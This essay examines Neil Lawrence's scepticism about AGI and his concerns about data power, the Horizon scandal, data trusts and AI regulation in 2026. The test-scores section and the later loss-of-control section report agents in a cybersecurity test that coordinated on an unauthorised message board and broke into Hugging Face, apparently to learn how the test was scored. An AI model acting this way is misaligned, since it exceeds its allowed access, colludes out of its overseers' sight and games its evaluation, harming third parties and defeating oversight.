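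Others share Lawrence's suspicion. In an Oxford lecture, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) called the AGI label a bit of "over marketing", since a complete intelligence had been the goal of AI from the start. Voices of VR's *Socratic dialogue on the future of AI* quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who say the same of the term "AI" itself. Lawrence's version is milder. When he sees "AI" in a headline, he mentally replaces it with "computers and statistics" and asks whether anyone would still be interested.

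All this is a good reason to distrust an announcement that AGI has arrived, but it tells us little about whether AGI is possible. Soares wants companies to stop building towards superintelligence, so it is hard to dismiss his claims about it as marketing. Lawrence also told Hg that "pretty much no one" in his field thinks a computer could simply replicate us. But in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Doing every task is not the same as replicating a person, so Lawrence may be right about his colleagues' view of human nature, but many of them clearly take the possibility of such machines seriously.

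He also objects to the origins of the idea. He told TechFirst that general intelligence goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman, who he says was trying to support Francis Galton, the founder of eugenics. That history is ugly, but the truth of Spearman's main observation doesn't depend on his motives. He observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and this has held up for over a century.

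### Test scores, long tasks and a break-in

Machines show a similar pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines more than 50 tests into one scale. Epoch gives each model a capability score and each test a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply results on that test rise with capability, choosing the values that best fit the actual results. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In *The Epoch Brief* of November 2026, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

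A single number per language model predicts its benchmark scores fairly well, which counts against Lawrence's claim that a single scale misrepresents intelligence. The number would predict them badly if the models' skills were as unrelated as speed and carrying capacity. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Epoch's Greg Burnham found a second, smaller pattern that the number misses, in which Anthropic's models were better at acting as agents and weaker at vision and mathematics than their general level suggested.

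Burnham also asked whether skills spread from one field to another or developers work on all the tests at once. An index of the speed, economy and safety of cars would have risen through the twentieth century because engineers were improving all three, but it would not help anyone decide whether to buy a van. The AI index does show that broad comparisons between models are meaningful. However, it does not cover untested abilities, and a high score does not mean that a model outperforms people in every field.

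METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software, so this ranks models in a known context, which Lawrence allows. But a 27-hour project involves many decisions, some planned and some improvised, and METR scores the agent on whether the job gets done. At that length, it is hard to separate the quality of the decisions from the quality of the system that makes them. The result is much weaker evidence about work with no checkable answer, such as teaching or nursing, and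 a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough to do important work unsupervised.

Mathematics is the clearest example of how far machine intelligence can reach. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), the result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room one needs to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had proved the three-dimensional case only the year before. The models found the proof on 18 October and by the next day had put it in a form that a computer could check. So whatever limits machine intelligence has, they do not stop it at the level of the best human specialists.

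Lawrence can accept this without giving up his vehicle analogy. He told TechFirst that AI keeps succeeding at things that highly intellectual people admire, such as chess and Go, while nobody had built a machine that could throw a no-look pass like the American footballer Patrick Mahomes. Proving a theorem is another thing that intellectuals admire. It is also unusually well suited to a machine, because a proof is either right or wrong and events in the world cannot change the problem while the machine is working on it. The proof shows how far machines can get in one field, but Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers nearly all fields.

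Lawrence sees AI as a tool that people use well or badly. In the book he jokes that none of the systems he has built ever showed him any ill will, or expressed itself at all. The evidence hardest to reconcile with this view comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

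Nobody had asked them to do this, and they showed no ill will. They had a goal and enough skill to pursue it by means their makers did not intend, which is all that Soares's argument requires. They also look a lot like the savant idiots that Lawrence thought incoherent in 2016, since breaking into another company is out of all proportion to the aim of learning about a marking scheme. They were not superintelligent, so his point about the definition stands, but they did combine clever means with a foolish goal.

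The break-in does not show that machines can do without people, because people supplied the agents' computers and set up the test. Nothing in METR's findings suggests that the agents were pursuing anything beyond a good result. The attack came from hundreds of agents sharing tips on a message board, which fits Lawrence's view of intelligence better than the usual image of a superintelligence as a single mind. He warns in his book against imagining intelligence as a single body, like the Terminator, and describes ant colonies and supply chains in which intelligence belongs to the whole network.

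## Who should hold power over AI

Lawrence warned about the people who own AI systems nearly a decade before his book came out. Early in 2015, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking called for regulation of AI research because they feared that machines might escape human control. In *Beware the Rise of the Digital Oligarchy* (2015), an article for the Guardian, Lawrence replied that he worried more about "the humans with enhanced powers of data access", since most historic problems seem to have come from people with too much power.

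### How data becomes power

The article starts with the Bank of St George in Genoa, which pooled its clients' money and grew powerful enough to finance the emperor Charles V and govern some of Genoa's possessions. Lawrence thinks data gives power in the same way. One purchase or message reveals little, but a company that links millions of them can estimate people's health, personality and plans. Very few people then hold power "wielded to the effect of many". He called this a data-oligarchy in the text and a digital oligarchy in the title. The BBC still used the second name ten years later, in *Neil Lawrence on taking down the 'digital oligarchy'* (2025).

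Christopher Columbus, a client of the bank, owned his money and could withdraw it. Lawrence complained that internet users had no such right over their data. But the comparison overstates how useful withdrawal would be, because a company that deletes someone's records can keep what its models have already learned from them, while a bank no longer has the money a client takes out.

In his 2017 paper, Lawrence gave the name System Zero to automated systems that use data about people to steer their behaviour, often without their noticing. The name builds on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's division of thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. System Zero sits underneath both and acts mainly on System 1.

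Lawrence's example is the social media feed. The company running it records what each user reads, clicks and shares. Its software predicts which posts will get a response from that user and puts them at the top. The company also tests variations on millions of people to see which works best, and the new clicks become data for the next round. People choosing quickly tend to pick whatever confirms their prejudices, so the feed fills with it. Lawrence thinks the system is "fully aligned with what we want, but not what we aspire to", and he stresses that there was "no grand plan".

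The bandwidth argument bears on the political one because nobody can read our thoughts, which lets us partly control who we are by choosing what to reveal. In the book, Lawrence argues that a detailed profile takes that choice away. He cites the law professor Arthur Miller, who warned in 1971 that twenty-page dossiers on every American would fit on one reel of tape.

Experiments support part of this. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order for three months around the 2020 American election. Those users spent much less time on the sites, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's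 feeds on X for about ten days to change how much hostile partisan material they saw. This moved their feelings about the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So ranking has a strong effect on attention and, over these short periods, a small one on opinion. Neither experiment measured the effect of ranking over a period as long as ten years.

In his review of *The Atomic Human*, Brian Clegg cautions that the book would make a reader think Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that used Facebook data, had been very good at reading personality from people's likes. He cites David Sumpter's book *Outnumbered*, which found the method useless for almost every trait.

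Lawrence does not think the owners fully control these systems either. He told Hg about visiting Facebook when it had nearly a billion users and released new code every week. He calls the number of people a change can reach its "blast radius", and says even a well-meaning company cannot foresee all the consequences at that scale. In his view, a few people have enormous influence that they do not understand, and the people affected rarely see the decisions, let alone get a chance to challenge them.

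### The Post Office and Horizon

Lawrence's most disturbing case is Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu that did not involve machine learning. The Post Office began installing it in branches across Britain in 1999. Software errors made branch accounts show shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office made the sub-postmasters who ran the branches cover these shortfalls and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that used Horizon evidence. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, which the sub-postmasters had no access to.

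*The Open Society and its AI* (2024), a blog post by Lawrence, explains the scandal through "intellectual debt", Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain's term for software that its makers cannot explain. A large system is too complicated for one person, so a company divides it among small teams that each understand only their own part. Lawrence concludes that neither the Post Office nor Fujitsu could control what they had deployed.

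The public inquiry reported in 2025 that some Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the Horizon accounting system could make errors, while the organisation kept insisting that the data was accurate. Complexity made the errors possible, but they led to convictions only because the Post Office had the power to ignore complaints. The state owned the Post Office, so breaking up the technology giants would not have helped.

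Lawrence says Fujitsu would never have got away with its claims if the software had been open source, with code anyone could read. Open code would have helped the defence, but a sub-postmaster also had to show what had gone wrong in a particular branch. When the sub-postmasters sued, their lawyers needed Fujitsu's internal log of known errors, and the Post Office resisted handing it over.

### Decisions, professions and data trusts

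Lawrence wants people to keep making the decisions that can change someone's life. In his University of Oxford lecture, *Use or Be Used*, he used university admissions as an example. A university can set fixed grades, which everybody can understand, or it can consider what each applicant has been through, which is more sensitive but harder for outsiders to check. He thinks that either method alone would be a dystopia and that the balance between them is a political choice. He warns in the lecture's abstract that if we hand decisions to machines we don't understand, "we lose control over our destiny".

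Having a person make the final decision is not enough. Horizon produced the figures, but human investigators, prosecutors, judges and juries decided how to act on them. They had the authority to reject them but lacked the information, or the will, to do so.

Lawrence wants to strengthen the professions. He takes this idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought open societies solve their problems through "piecemeal social engineers" such as lawyers, accountants and civil administrators. In Lawrence's view, software has replaced the letters and ledgers these people worked with, which has moved power to the technology companies. He wants systems that an administrator can question directly, and thinks language models that write code could help build them. The Post Office's Horizon case suggests that professionals' independence matters as much as their tools. The Post Office hired forensic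 accountants, Second Sight, who found problems with the system, and later ended their contract.

The 2015 article proposed a right to have personal data deleted. European law has included one since 2018, with exceptions, but most people have neither the time nor the knowledge to use such rights. Lawrence accepts in his slides for *Data Governance for Ethical AI* (2021) that the law "cannot by itself reverse the power-asymmetry" between people and the organisations holding their data.

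He therefore favours data trusts. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Data Trusts Initiative*, an organisation would pool people's legal rights over data, and its trustees would negotiate for all of them, much as a union does for workers. *Bottom-up data Trusts*, which Lawrence wrote with the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix, rejects a single model for everyone. People who want to support medical research could join a different trust from those who care most about privacy.

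Progress has been modest. Lawrence (2022) reported in *AI and Data Trusts* that the initiative had funded seven research projects and supported three real-world pilots in its first 18 months. A union has power because an employer needs its members' work, but a company with a billion users would hardly notice if ten thousand of them withdrew their data. Trusts look more promising for data such as patient records, which are scarce and which a hospital or drug company needs permission to use.

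### What the public asked for

Lawrence also wants the public to set the priorities for AI. He was in the working group for a Royal Society study that asked people in 2017 what they wanted from machine learning. They saw the greatest benefit in health. In social care, they feared losing emotional contact and hoped at best for machines that would give carers more time with patients. They thought machine learning could help the police but worried about stereotyping, and they did not want software to steer children into a career too young. They saw no point in machines that write poetry or make art, though Lawrence thinks the most obvious progress since then has been in those areas.

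In September 2024 Lawrence's ai@cam programme brought together 40 members of the public in Liverpool and Cambridge to meet AI experts and discuss health, education, policing and energy. ai@cam's *A future vision for AI* (2024) reports that participants wanted guardrails to increase democratic control over AI in public services, and valued human contact. A later dialogue with Cambridgeshire residents was about local government. ai@cam's *The next phase of the AI conversation* (2026) found that people had stopped asking whether councils should use AI and wanted to know where it was the right tool.

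Forty people can't represent a country, and the organisers chose the subject. Participants who were asked about public services were unlikely to say much about superintelligence or who should own data centres. So when Lawrence tells Hg that people ask for better healthcare and not killer robots, this is weak evidence that they aren't worried about the robots. It is better evidence that ordinary people can give specific and sensible answers, as the 2017 group did, though nobody building the systems had to listen to them.

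### Clegg's objection

Clegg accepts that the essential thing is to stop AI from making life-changing decisions unchecked by humans, but he complains that the book doesn't suggest "how we get practically from here to there". Data trusts and dialogues are only a partial answer, because neither can force a large company to do anything.

Lawrence and Montgomery (2026), in *Mind the gap*, offer a better answer. They argue that AI has not followed public demand because the attention economy, in which companies profit by holding people's attention, has captured the incentives for innovation. They propose an "attention reinvestment cycle". For example, if an AI tool saves a nurse an hour a day on notes, the nurse spends part of that hour adapting the tool to the ward and shares the result with other wards, which then save time too.

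This cycle at least makes clear who would act and what they would gain, and it could start in one hospital without a new law. It depends on the nurse keeping the hour. A hospital that is short of staff is likely to fill it with more patients, and Lawrence told his Oxford audience that he didn't think hospitals and social care had a good record of giving carers more time. The cycle also doesn't require the digital oligarchy to give anything up, and it could leave thousands of nurses depending on models that a few companies own.

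### Loss of control

Soares and others who fear superintelligence think arguing about who owns AI misses the greater danger, which is that the owners could lose control of their machines and have no power to share. Lawrence answered this kind of worry in *Boogeyman Diplomacy* (2023), written around the time of Britain's AI summit. His father-in-law once kept Lawrence's small son away from a rubbish heap by telling him that a boogeyman lived behind the garage. Lawrence would rather have warned him about the broken glass and nails. He thought it was the same mistake to focus the summit on long-term risks.

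The comparison is less convincing now that hundreds of OpenAI's agents have broken into another company, in July 2026. The damage fell far short of what Soares fears, but loss of control can't be dismissed as a story for children. A government can also guard against both dangers at once, because outside testing and the power to block a model would restrain a reckless company in either case.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) connects the two worries. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI can do the work more cheaply, each organisation has a reason to employ fewer people, and one that refuses may lose to its competitors. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to voters, who then find it harder to protect their place in the economy. People could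 permanently lose control this way without any single machine seizing it.

Countries that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent. Many of their governments are poorly accountable to the public, but Norway shows that strong institutions can survive oil wealth. The argument also changes what Lawrence's remedies have to achieve. He fears that a few people will hold too much power, while Kulveit and colleagues think competition could take power from those people too. If keeping a person in charge of decisions makes a company slower, a rule requiring this has to bind all its competitors or it will not last.

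Pedro Domingos, a University of Washington computer scientist who was also an MLST guest in 2024, opposes any regulation of AI. In *The Master Algorithm* (2015) he wrote that the real problem with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". That sounds like Lawrence's System Zero, but Domingos wants to solve the problem with better AI, which would not fix the one Lawrence describes. The fault lies in what the company rewards a feed for, so a feed that predicted clicks more accurately would be better at exploiting people's prejudices.

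Opponents of regulation have a stronger point when they say that big companies can afford to comply more easily than small ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) examined websites just after Europe's data protection law took effect in 2018. The sites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15%, and concentration among those suppliers rose by 17%. A law meant to give people power over their data had, at least at first, helped the biggest companies. That is a reason to write rules that apply mainly to the largest developers. It doesn't justify having no rules, since the sub-postmasters needed more disclosure.

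### Concentration in 2026

The spending figures support Lawrence. According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total of up to $740 billion is about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion the four companies spent in 2025, and very few governments could match it.

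The audiences are concentrated too. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) reports that Google's assistant had passed a billion monthly users. A weekly count is stricter than a monthly one, so OpenAI's lead is larger than the difference between these figures. These companies compete hard, but rivals can still form an oligarchy, and competition between a few giants doesn't give the public a say in what they build.

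Open-weight models are the best evidence on the other side, because they spread the use of AI much more widely than the word "oligarchy" suggests. Their developers publish the models' internal numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify a copy. The best ones are Chinese and only some months behind the leading American models. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone else, and the developer cannot take it back. But developers can stop publishing new models, and downloading one doesn't give anyone the reach of a company with a billion users.

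The figures also point to a weakness in Lawrence's remedies. In 2015 he saw accumulated personal data as the source of power, and data trusts follow from that view. Most of the money now goes on chips, buildings and electricity, and companies train language models largely on text that is already public. Even a trust with full control of its members' personal data would have little influence over a company whose main advantage is computing power.

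### Congress and the November dispute

By 4 December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) says each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

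The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what Lawrence wants, because it would make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, so somebody would have to answer for the machine's actions. The main provisions of all three deal with dangerous models and would do little about who owns the computing. A power to block models could also conflict with Lawrence's support for open development, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

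In November company leaders argued in public about how much power people should ever give to AI. Axios's *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Newsweek that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, and that AI should stay subject to democratic processes.

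Amodei distinguished between AI governing a society and AI completing a task such as driving a car. Lawrence would keep AI out of decisions much smaller than governing, and Clegg thinks Lawrence's principle probably rules out driverless cars too. Decisions about loans, university places and criminal charges fall between Amodei's two examples, which don't settle who should make them. These are the decisions Lawrence most wants people to keep.
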